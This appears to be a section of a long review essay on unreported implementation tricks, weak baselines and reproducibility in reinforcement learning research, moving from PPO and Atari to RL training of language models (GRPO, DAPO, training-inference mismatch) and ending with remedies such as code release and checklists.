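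Researchers have an incentive to neglect their baselines, but they don't always do so. Kaiser and colleagues tuned their Rainbow baseline extensively but for the wrong length of training, which looks more like a mistake than a lack of effort. Researchers have also spent months watching their own method fail, so they have a good idea which settings to change, and they have no such experience with somebody else's algorithm.

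The amount of computation needed is another innocent reason. Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on 14 small classic tasks about 334,000 times per combination, or roughly 37 million runs. They treated these results as the truth and drew smaller samples from them to find how many seeds a researcher would need. They advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more seeds, unless one algorithm was far ahead of the rest.

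Running one algorithm 100 times on each of 50 Atari games would take almost 55 years on a single graphics processor. Many researchers therefore can't run such a comparison. Limited computing power makes comparisons small and noisy, but it doesn't by itself explain why the errors so often favour the new method.

### What rivals gain and critics earn

A laboratory that publishes a trick gives its competitors a better starting point and strengthens the baseline its own next method must beat. Money may add to the pressure to leave tricks unreported, as Lipton and Steinhardt write that investors sometimes fund a startup on the basis of a single paper.

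There is little evidence that researchers working on games and simulated robots withheld tricks to stay ahead of rivals, and their history of sharing code suggests otherwise. OpenAI put PPO's tricks in public code that anyone could copy. The groups whose results Tucker and colleagues overturned had also released their code, which is how the problems were found. Rivalry is a more plausible motive for companies that keep the training of their language models confidential.

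Omissions may also persist because researchers get little credit for finding them. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) describes a 2024 paper that claimed its new optimizer beat a widely used one. A researcher discovered that the older optimizer was badly tuned, but said publicly that the research community wouldn't value a paper about it. He never documented the finding outside Twitter. In another of the paper's examples, a critique in the online journal *Distill* had 2% as many citations as the work it criticized.

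Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. The citation figure is especially hard to interpret because everyone who works on a famous paper's topic cites it. A fairer test would compare critiques with ordinary papers by similar researchers.

Critical work can also get into prominent conferences. Henderson and colleagues published theirs at AAAI, and Engstrom and colleagues at ICLR. These examples don't settle whether checking is poorly rewarded either, because critiques that nobody wrote up can't be counted. Even if the rewards are weak, they can explain only why an omission goes uncorrected for years, not why it happened.

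### More papers than reviewers can check

Conferences receive far more submissions than they used to. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, count 4,833 papers with public ratings at ICLR 2023 and 40,458 at ICLR 2027. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people.

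Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a review takes three hours. A reviewer might read an appendix in that time, but could hardly trace 37 details through a large library or retrain a baseline. Hundal and colleagues needed about 10,000 GPU-hours to compare programs.

ICLR's reviews have also become less informative. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying judgments of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, where 1 would mean complete agreement. The decline seems to have come from fewer papers standing out. By 2025, six in ten ratings were one of the two marginal scores on either side of the acceptance threshold. Careless reviewing is a less likely explanation, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023.

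Having so many papers close to the acceptance threshold could strengthen the incentive to omit tricks, because a slightly better results table might decide whether a paper gets in. But it also makes acceptance depend more on luck, which weakens the reward for any particular choice an author makes. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Peer review at ICML, a third main conference, also shows signs of strain. In 2026, the conference let reviewers choose a ban on language models, choose limited use, or say they would accept either. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organizers rejected 497 papers because the reviewers responsible for them had agreed to the ban and broken it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a later survey in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model.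 In the accompanying randomized experiment, however, the policy had almost no effect on papers' scores or final decisions.

Reviewer overload can't be the original cause of unreported tricks, because Henderson and colleagues documented the problem in 2017, when conferences were much smaller. Overload may be making the problem worse, but the studies of reviewing don't show whether it is, because they didn't test whether reviewers notice missing implementation details.

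### Oversight, habit and inherited code

Hundal and colleagues don't believe that the inconsistencies they found between programs were "in any way intentional", and call them oversights in a highly complex field. They made this judgment after reading the code and contacting developers, but they didn't study motives. The judgment also concerns library maintainers, who usually have no new algorithm to promote, so it doesn't rule out intent among researchers who do.

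The maintainers have nothing obvious to gain from a wrong time limit or an unusual form of value clipping, yet such differences turn up in their programs. This kind of discrepancy can therefore arise without publication incentives.

Some omissions probably come from tacit knowledge, which people use without thinking to write it down. Castro quotes Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook, which says that applications of reinforcement learning "typically require as much art as science", and he says this is still true. He also says that most or all of the successful real-world applications he lists needed a team of experts. An expert who has normalized observations in every program for years may no longer see it as a choice. Raff's experience also suggests that tacit knowledge matters, since he reproduced far more of the papers whose authors answered his questions.

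Other choices come with the software. A researcher who installs a library accepts dozens of defaults, such as whether an Atari episode ends with the loss of a life, and can't report a default without knowing it exists. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers in which researchers treated different programs as interchangeable, and 16 of these were from NeurIPS or ICML in 2023. So even researchers who publish at the leading conferences may not consider that their choice of program could change their results.

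Inherited code can explain how one omission spreads through hundreds of later papers, but not the first omission, because somebody had to write the line before others could copy it. Incentives can also keep accidental mistakes in the code. If a new method loses to the baseline, its inventor has good reason to search the code for mistakes. If it wins, the inventor is likely to stop searching, and any mistake that helped it win remains.

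### A selection model with invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much damage this could do without any dishonesty. Suppose researchers carry out 100 projects, each testing a new method against a baseline, and publish only when the new method wins. In 20 projects the new method is an improvement, and 16 of those win. In the other 80 it adds nothing. If the baseline has the same tricks as the new method, 4 of the 80 win by luck. If the baseline lacks a useful trick that the new method has, 32 of the 80 win.

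| | Published, real gain | Published, no real gain | Total published | Share with a real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline has the same tricks | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| Baseline lacks a trick | 16 | 32 | 48 | 33% |

A reader can trust four papers in five when the baselines are matched, but when the baseline lacks a trick that the new method uses, two papers in three credit an idea that does nothing. The new methods in those 32 papers did score higher, but because of the trick. The researchers may all have reported their scores accurately and believed their own conclusions.

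The missing trick raises the rate of false wins from 5% (4 of 80) to 40% (32 of 80). It wouldn't have to be very powerful to do this. Suppose scores are normally distributed and winning means passing a one-sided t-test at the 5% level, with five seeds per method. A trick that raises scores by one standard deviation between runs would then give a useless idea about a 40% chance of winning.

The result depends on the assumptions. A baseline without the trick would also be easier for real improvements to beat, and if all 20 of them won, 20 of 52 papers (38%) would report a real gain. If researchers matched the baseline in half of all projects, the share would be 16 of 34 (47%). The proportion of good ideas matters even more. If 50 of the 100 ideas were real improvements and the success rates stayed the same, 40 of 60 papers (67%) would be right even with the weaker baseline.

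A bad habit could also spread without anyone recommending it or even noticing it. In the model, researchers who match their baselines publish 20 papers per 100 projects, and researchers who don't match them publish 48. If jobs and funding depend on the number of publications, the second group will train more students, who may learn to set up experiments the same way.

Selection also makes it harder to infer motives from mistakes. Suppose coding errors are equally likely to handicap the new method or the baseline. Researchers tend to fix the code or abandon the project when an error handicaps the new method, but to publish when it handicaps the baseline. Published errors would then mostly favour new methods, even though the errors were random. Some published errors do favour baselines. For example, the DrQ paper listed scores for SimPLe that were too high.

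### Can anyone tell omission from oversight?

The sources on deep reinforcement learning discussed here contain no good evidence of deliberate omission, such as a message in which an author decides to hide a trick or an ablation that an author ran and suppressed. Releasing code and being willing to add ablations on request both suggest that an omission was an oversight, but only weakly, because a researcher might release code and hope that nobody reads it.

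Leaving reward scaling out of a paper is weak evidence of an intent to mislead, which is difficult to establish even in much more blatant cases. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with placeholders where results should be. Some contain tables of numbers and a note to replace these with real measurements before submission. Shah says the notes don't establish whether the experiments took place or whether anyone meant to mislead.

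Schaeffer and colleagues allege that researchers intentionally suppressed contradictory evidence in an ICLR 2025 paper, and that the conference highlighted the paper even though the official responsible for it had recommended rejection. Their source is a public comment by Schaeffer himself, and they acknowledge that such stories probably have another side.

Researchers have shown that tricks can change scores, that papers omit some of them, and that baselines sometimes get less suitable settings than new methods. They have also shown that most papers compare scores and that reviewers handle far more submissions than before. The claim that incentives cause the omissions is a reasonable inference from these facts, especially for weak baselines, where it is easy to see how researchers benefit from the mistake. For details missing from the text, habit and inherited code seem at least as likely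 as incentives to be the cause.

An experiment could test part of the explanation by randomly giving reviewers one of two versions of the same paper. One version would credit the whole gain to a new idea, and the other would list the tricks and report how much of the gain came from them. Lower ratings for the second version would be direct evidence that reviewers penalize disclosure. Interviews with authors about particular omissions would also help, though people may not remember why they left out a line several years ago.

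### In defence of competing for scores

The most important argument for score-driven research is that a score can be genuine even when the explanation for it is wrong. Castro notes that agents can now reach superhuman performance on Atari with the small amount of experience that the Atari 100k benchmark allows. That gain in sample efficiency matters to anyone who wants to use the agents, whichever tricks produced it.

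Such progress would be hard to see without shared benchmarks. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 1988 complaint by Paul Cohen and Adele Howe that AI researchers rarely published evaluations of performance and simply described their systems. Readers had little chance of telling which system worked better. Castro adds that Atari games have an advantage as tests because professional designers made them for people to enjoy, so researchers couldn't shape the tasks to suit their own methods.

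Competition can also expose mistakes. Van Hasselt and colleagues could challenge SimPLe within months because Kaiser and colleagues had published scores on a fixed set of games. If the tasks had been private, the weak Rainbow baseline might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Shared code spreads useful tricks to people who have never heard of them. Someone who downloads Stable-Baselines3 to control a robot gets advantage normalization and carefully scaled starting weights without reading about either. For that person, having a program that works matters more than knowing why it works. But bad choices, such as value clipping, spread in the same way.

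Benchmarks can also mislead a whole field about what is worth pursuing. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that many factors besides an algorithm's quality determine whether it looks superior, and that peer review and investment help determine which tasks count. Castro worries that researchers leave Atari for newer benchmarks partly because it is easier to show gains on them. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks in a smaller role, to check whether an idea still works outside a carefully controlled experiment.

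The remaining argument is that a fast, messy process might produce more progress than a careful one. Readers of an early draft made this argument to Lipton and Steinhardt, citing a breakthrough image recognition paper that combined several techniques without ablations. Some of the techniques later turned out to be unnecessary, but the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt accept the point but reply that careful experiments also contributed to deep learning's success, and that meeting their standards often takes only a few extra days.

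The estimate of a few days covers only listing the known tricks in a program and stating which of them the baseline also has. The thousands of runs that Jordan and colleagues call for are meant to prove that one algorithm is better than another, which can take an enormous amount of computation. The computation needed for rigorous benchmarking is therefore a poor excuse for leaving out the list.

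## Does reinforcement learning for language models have the same problem?

Companies also use reinforcement learning, often PPO or a close variant, to train language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Small choices in the code have caused much the same problems there as in games and robot control.

### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to these probabilities. An episode is a complete response, and the reward usually comes at its end.

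In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. If its scores for two responses differ by 1, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. PPO then trains the language model on

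reward = score − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so there is no need for a reward model. A correct answer might earn 1 and a wrong one 0. Many researchers train on such tasks with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value network. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

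A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

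GRPO has no value network, so it doesn't need tricks like value clipping. But it introduces new choices, such as whether to divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and what to do with a response that reaches the length limit before it gives an answer.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarizer

In 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes rebuilding this system from scratch and lists 25 details. Some only describe the data, but others can ruin a model.

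One implementation detail concerns the token that marks the end of a text. Programmers often use the same token to pad short texts to a common length. The training program ignores padding, so it also ignores the end of each summary, and the model never learns to stop writing.

The reward model's score is also meaningful only at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's program gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary without one, as an earlier OpenAI project had done. They also had to make "an educated guess" that the program went through the same posts repeatedly, because OpenAI trained for a million episodes but had only 116,722 posts.

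Huang and colleagues report that the paper and the code disagree in one place. The paper gives the distribution of the reward model's last-layer weights as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the network, while they read the code as using N(0, 1/√(d + 1)). This may be only a difference in notation, because the second number in the brackets can stand for either the variance or the standard deviation, and a variance of 1/(d + 1) is equivalent to a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1).

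The rebuilt system worked well overall. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best large model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues trained each size of model with four seeds, but two of the smallest model's runs failed. They earned higher rewards than the others, yet the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. In one example, the model ran its words together without spaces.

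### What DAPO disclosed

*DAPO* (2025), a paper by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, complains that leading companies conceal key details of how they train models to reason, citing OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's technical report on R1. DeepSeek had reported scoring 47% on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics exam for strong American school students, after training the publicly available model Qwen2.5-32B. The DAPO team applied plain GRPO to the same model and got 30%.

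The team inferred that the R1 report may have left out critical details, and noted that other groups had run into similar difficulties. This is reasonable but not certain, since a replication can also fall short because of different training data or the replicators' own mistakes. The team then released its own code and data and described the changes that raised its score to 50%:

| Change, added in this order | What it does | Score | Gain |
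|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 | |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores responses cut off by the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Clip-higher | Raises the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Gradually lowers the reward as a response nears the limit | 41 | 3 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token the same weight | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong | 50 | 8 |

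Clip-higher is meant to keep the model's responses varied. With the usual bound of 1.2, the objective rewards raising a token's probability from 0.01 only as far as 0.012 in one round of updates, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The model can therefore easily become more certain of what it already says, but has trouble learning an unusual step.

The token-level loss gives every token equal weight, regardless of the length of the response. GRPO originally averaged the loss over the tokens within each response and then over the responses. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 10,000, each token of the longer one gets a hundredth of the weight, so training barely discourages long, rambling failures.

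The gains in the table depend on the order in which the changes were added, as they did with PPO's tricks, so dynamic sampling could add more or less than 8 points in a different order. Each score is also an average over 32 attempts at the exam by the same trained model. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in answering, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if the model were trained again, and the table doesn't include the spread between training runs.

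The DAPO paper also reports beating DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. But dynamic sampling generates extra responses and discards many of them, so one step can use more experience than a step of plain GRPO. Comparisons of sample efficiency on Atari have the same problem with units.

Some of these tricks have since become part of the baseline. *DyJR* (2026), a paper on reusing old responses during training, uses the name GRPO for a version that already has the raised clipping bound and the token-level average. Trained with the same software on a smaller model, DAPO averaged 30.8% on six mathematics benchmarks and GRPO 29.8%. The GRPO figure is the mean of three runs and the DAPO figure comes from one, so the one-point difference could easily be luck. This doesn't contradict the original 20-point gain, because the model, data and tests were different. But a reader who sees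 "GRPO" in a results table can no longer tell from the name which tricks it includes.

### Contradictory advice

Papers on these methods often recommend opposite things. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation, while its variant Dr. GRPO removes this step to avoid bias. GRPO normalizes over responses to the same prompt, whereas REINFORCE++ normalizes over the whole batch. GRPO and DAPO also differ in whether they average over responses or tokens.

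Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, suspected that the papers disagreed because their models and data differed. They tested each trick separately in the same program, on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They included both "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, and "aligned" models, which have had further training. They trained the models on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 problems each, and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

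Most of the tricks helped in some settings and not in others:

| Trick | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Aligned models | Base models, where it had little effect or did harm |
| Token-level loss | Base models | Aligned models, where averaging by response was mostly better |
| Leaving out the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
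| Overlong filtering | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens, where the benefit was small |

On easy problems, nearly all responses are correct, so the standard deviation of their rewards is tiny and dividing by it greatly enlarges the updates. The best upper bound for clip-higher also differed between the aligned models. It was 1.32, the highest value tested, for the smaller model and 1.28 for the larger one.

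Liu and colleagues then combined only two tricks, the token-level loss and a normalization that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the whole batch's standard deviation. The combination, Lite PPO, outperformed both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO on base models. This suggests that some of DAPO's parts are unnecessary for base models, but the comparison somewhat favours Lite PPO. The researchers chose its two tricks because these had done well on the same models and benchmarks, whereas DAPO's inventors had designed theirs for a much larger model. The published settings also list only one seed.

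### Scores that change without any training

A language model's score can vary between runs even without retraining, because the model's output tokens are sampled at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 seeds each. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 percentage points between seeds. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points.

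Other choices had effects of a similar size. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8 points. Two popular evaluation programs produced the same score for one model, 26.6%, but different scores for another, 22.2% and 17.7%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models under standard conditions, with ten seeds for the small exams. Three models called Open-RS had been reported to gain 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. In the new tests, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, while the model they were trained from scored 28.7%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, reached 37.0% and was the only one of that model's descendants to improve robustly across benchmarks.

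Some of the conclusions are debatable. The researchers found no significant improvement for a model called STILL-3, though it averaged 6 points more than its starting model on AIME 2024. That difference is about 2.6 standard errors if the ten evaluations are treated as independent. The uncertainty about performance on other questions is larger, and STILL-3 led by only 1.7 points on the 2025 exam.

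These seeds affect only the answers, not the training. Training again with another seed would produce a different model with its own spread of results, so the study's error bars are too small for judging a training method. The experiments with Reddit summaries show how much results can vary between training seeds.

### Baselines that scored too low

Underestimating the starting model's score can make any training look effective. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, several of which reported gains from very little information. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with official or standardized scores for the same model. Most of the papers reported a baseline that was far too low, and in several, the model scored lower after training than it should have scored before.

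*Spurious Rewards*, the most surprising of the seven papers, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 28.8 points. The paper put the model's accuracy before training at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, and two other papers reported similar figures.

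With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6 points (49 + 21.4 − 64.3) and the gain from correct rewards to about 13.5. Random rewards would produce less than half the gain of correct ones, instead of three-quarters. Much of the original gain might have come from the model learning to format answers as the test program required, which a better prompt could also achieve.

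This calculation assumes that a better evaluation would raise only the baseline. In the comments on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a version of the criticism on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that it might add 15 points to every score, before and after training. The critics agreed that re-evaluating all the models in the same way would be best, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models hadn't been released. The reader concluded that the papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims, which is fairer than calling the claims false. Prabhu worked on both the criticism and the standardized scores, so the two are not entirely independent.

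A training algorithm can change a model's behaviour even when the rewards are random. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues constructed a problem with two equally good actions, so there was nothing to learn. A simple policy gradient method called REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO came to favour whichever action the starting policy had preferred. If a model's preferred answers are mostly correct, this bias could raise its score without any information from the rewards.

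That would also help explain why random rewards often failed with other model families, such as Llama. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces conflicting conclusions about such results to how well a model already suits the task. A finding from one Qwen model may therefore reflect that model's properties more than the effects of reinforcement learning.

### Two programs with the same weights

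Another problem comes from the software that runs the model. Most training systems use one program, such as vLLM, to generate responses quickly and another, such as FSDP, to recompute the probabilities of the same tokens and update the weights. The two programs don't give every token the same probability, even though they load identical weights.

The cause is rounding. Most researchers store the numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003. If it starts with 1, each 0.003 is too small to change the total, which stays at 1. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.006, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. The generating and training programs do billions of these additions in different orders, so they round differently.

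The differences are usually tiny but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1 in log probability, a factor of about 2.7. In one example, the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

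PPO and GRPO need the probability of each token under the policy that chose it. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the training program gives it 0.4, training is "off-policy", meaning that the data came from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. Many systems hide this problem by recomputing the old probability with the training program. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is then 0.4/0.4 = 1 before the first update, as if the two policies were identical. Huang and colleagues had to turn off dropout in their summarizer to prevent a similar error, because dropout would have made the probabilities random.

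To measure the damage, the zero-mismatch study introduced VeXact, a generating program that matches the training program's probabilities exactly. The study compared two REINFORCE training runs of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one using vLLM and the other using VeXact. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, and then its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534.

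The team also trained a smaller model with GRPO. With VeXact, the average reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovered, and eventually collapsed to almost zero. Using vLLM's own probabilities in the ratio avoided the total collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. Two more seeds gave similar results. Because each pair of runs differed only in the mismatch, this is strong evidence that rounding alone can make training fail.

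Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the mismatch by switching from BF16 to FP16, an older 16-bit format with eight times the precision. In FP16, adding 1, 0.003 and 0.003 gives about 1.0059 in either order. Across whole responses, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller than with BF16.

They tested this on 1,460 problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should get close to 100%. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in the training library VeRL and 84% in another, Oat, before it collapsed. The best corrected version reached 95%. With FP16, accuracy rose to 99%.

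The researchers have proposed several other fixes, each with drawbacks:

| Fix | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Multiply each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities (0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in the example), up to a limit | Can add about 25% to the cost of training, and the mismatch remains when people use the model |
| FP16 | Rounds more finely | Can't store numbers above about 65,000, which may cause trouble in very large models |
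| Matched calculations | Make both programs add numbers in the same order | Slower |
| Router replay | Reuses the generating program's choices in models that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks | Applies only to such models |

Importance weights don't remove all the bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correcting each token's probability doesn't correct for the text before it, which also came from the other policy. In the VeXact experiments, however, limiting the weights and rejecting badly mismatched responses produced results close to those without any mismatch.

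Sampling, as well as rounding, can cause the mismatch. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a generating program may exclude unlikely tokens before it draws one but report the probabilities from before the exclusion. The training program then receives the wrong probability, however precisely both programs calculate. Developers are also moving to coarser numbers to save time and memory. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a training system that uses 8-bit numbers and has to correct for the mismatch.

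Engstrom and colleagues don't count general software, such as the generating program, as a trick, but it still affects training and can distort comparisons. When Qi and colleagues compared several algorithms under FP16, the differences between them almost disappeared. Some of these algorithms had looked better than GRPO mainly because they were less affected by a rounding problem. Papers that report only an algorithm's formula and hyperparameters omit the number format, which can matter more than the algorithm.

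### Secrecy, cost and familiar test questions

Reinforcement learning for language models has many of the same problems as earlier work with PPO and Atari. Tricks account for a large share of the gains and their effects depend on one another, different implementations of the same algorithm get different scores, and baselines are often too weak. Qi and colleagues found and fixed a bug in VeRL's implementation of Dr. GRPO. But three difficulties are new or much worse.

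Commercial secrecy can make unreported tricks harder to find. OpenAI left tricks out of the PPO paper but released the code, so outsiders could eventually find them. When a company releases neither its training code nor its data, outsiders can only attempt a replication, and if it fails, they can't tell which detail is missing. The DAPO team found a method that works, but its success doesn't show whether DeepSeek used a similar one. Liu and colleagues say that companies often keep models closed for commercial or strategic reasons, and they ask for more implementation details in technical reports. Some companies do share such details, and employees of ByteDance and Alibaba wrote two of the most detailed accounts of these tricks.

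Computing time is another obstacle. Each main run in *DyJR* took 32 GPUs about 20 hours, or 640 GPU-hours, to train a model with only 4 billion parameters. If a comparison needs 16 seeds for each of two methods, as in the earlier example of a 5-point gain, it would take 20,480 GPU-hours. That is about twice what Hundal and colleagues used to compare five PPO programs. *DyJR* ran its method and three baselines three times each, more than many papers do, but most of its ablations are single runs.

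Finally, a language model may have been trained on the test, because its enormous training text can include exam questions and their solutions. An Atari agent also usually trains on the game it will be tested on, but that overlap is well known. Even without a leak, researchers can overfit to an exam by repeatedly choosing the settings that score best on it.

A newer exam offers a partial check. The table shows how much several models gained from reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, calculated from the average scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured:

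| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |

Oat-Zero and LIMR improved a lot on the older exam but not at all on the 2025 one, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The 2025 exam also seems to be harder, since the model both started from solved 20.7% of the older questions but only 8.7% of the 2025 ones. A modest real improvement might therefore not show. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Open Reasoner Zero started from a model that solved none of the 2025 questions and still gained almost 16 points.

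## Which remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Most of the remedies tried so far help people rerun a program. Fewer help them find its unreported tricks, and hardly any measure what the tricks contribute. For example, someone can download OpenAI's PPO code and reproduce the published score in Breakout without ever learning that the code clips value predictions.

### Releasing code

Researchers share far more code than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, about 92% of them empirical. Among the empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

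The model counted code as available if the paper linked to it, without checking the link, so an empty repository counted the same as a complete one. The estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible (the same number by coincidence) is even less certain, because it extrapolates from attempts to repeat 22 earlier studies. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates run from about 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and from 15% to 58% for papers with only data. The 2024 estimate would be about 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their intervals, and 78% if both were at the top.

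Papers that link to code often provide only part of it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent, AuditOwl, to inspect 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. It retrieved code for 87 of them but found the code behind every result it traced for only 8. If the baseline's code is missing, a reader can't check whether the baseline used the same tricks as the new method.

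Releasing code makes it possible to find unreported tricks, but someone still has to study the code, as Engstrom et al. and Tucker et al. did. OpenAI had published PPO's code almost three years before anyone reported how much of PPO's lead over TRPO came from the tricks.

### Checklists

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR introduced an optional statement in 2022. Authors fill in the checklists themselves, and Iversen and colleagues point out that conferences rarely verify the answers.

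Code sharing was already increasing before conferences introduced checklists or statements. Across all five conferences, the share of papers with open code grew by about 4.2 percentage points a year up to 2018 and 5.8 points a year afterwards. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* compared the trends before and after each conference's checklist or statement for seven items: pseudocode, code, datasets, how the data were split, hardware, software versions, and experimental set-up. The trend became steeper in 15 of the 35 comparisons, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance (p = 0.84).

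This isn't strong evidence that checklists are useless. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist, and a trend has to flatten as it approaches 100%. The trend for open datasets, which 91% of papers now use, has already flattened. At NeurIPS, which has had a checklist longest, the trend became steeper for five of the seven items, compared with 10 of 28 elsewhere. But five or more out of seven would happen by chance about 23% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that checklists work.

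The clearest change is in hardware reporting. The share of NeurIPS papers describing the computers they used rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 points a year after it. Authors will apparently add a specific fact if a form requires it, at least when doing so is easy and has no downside for them.

None of the seven checklist items requires a list of implementation tricks. Researchers could truthfully tick the boxes for code, pseudocode and experimental set-up in a PPO paper even if reward scaling appeared only in the code. An item that required them to list the differences between the equations and the code, and to state which of these the baseline shares, would address the problem more directly, but only for tricks they know about.

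### Programs that are easier to read

CleanRL's developers put everything for one algorithm and one family of tasks into a single file, so a reader looking for PPO's starting weights doesn't have to search another algorithm's folder, as they did in OpenAI's Baselines. CleanRL's developers also document details that they found in original code but not in papers, as they did for Phasic Policy Gradient. CleanRL is one of the few remedies designed to expose tricks. Its drawback is duplicated code, which means that a correction to a step shared by ten algorithms has to be made in ten files.

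Readers may not question a line of code even when it is easy to see. CleanRL's PPO for continuous actions still treats an episode that reaches the time limit as if the agent had fallen, and Janssens noticed this only because he was comparing several libraries.

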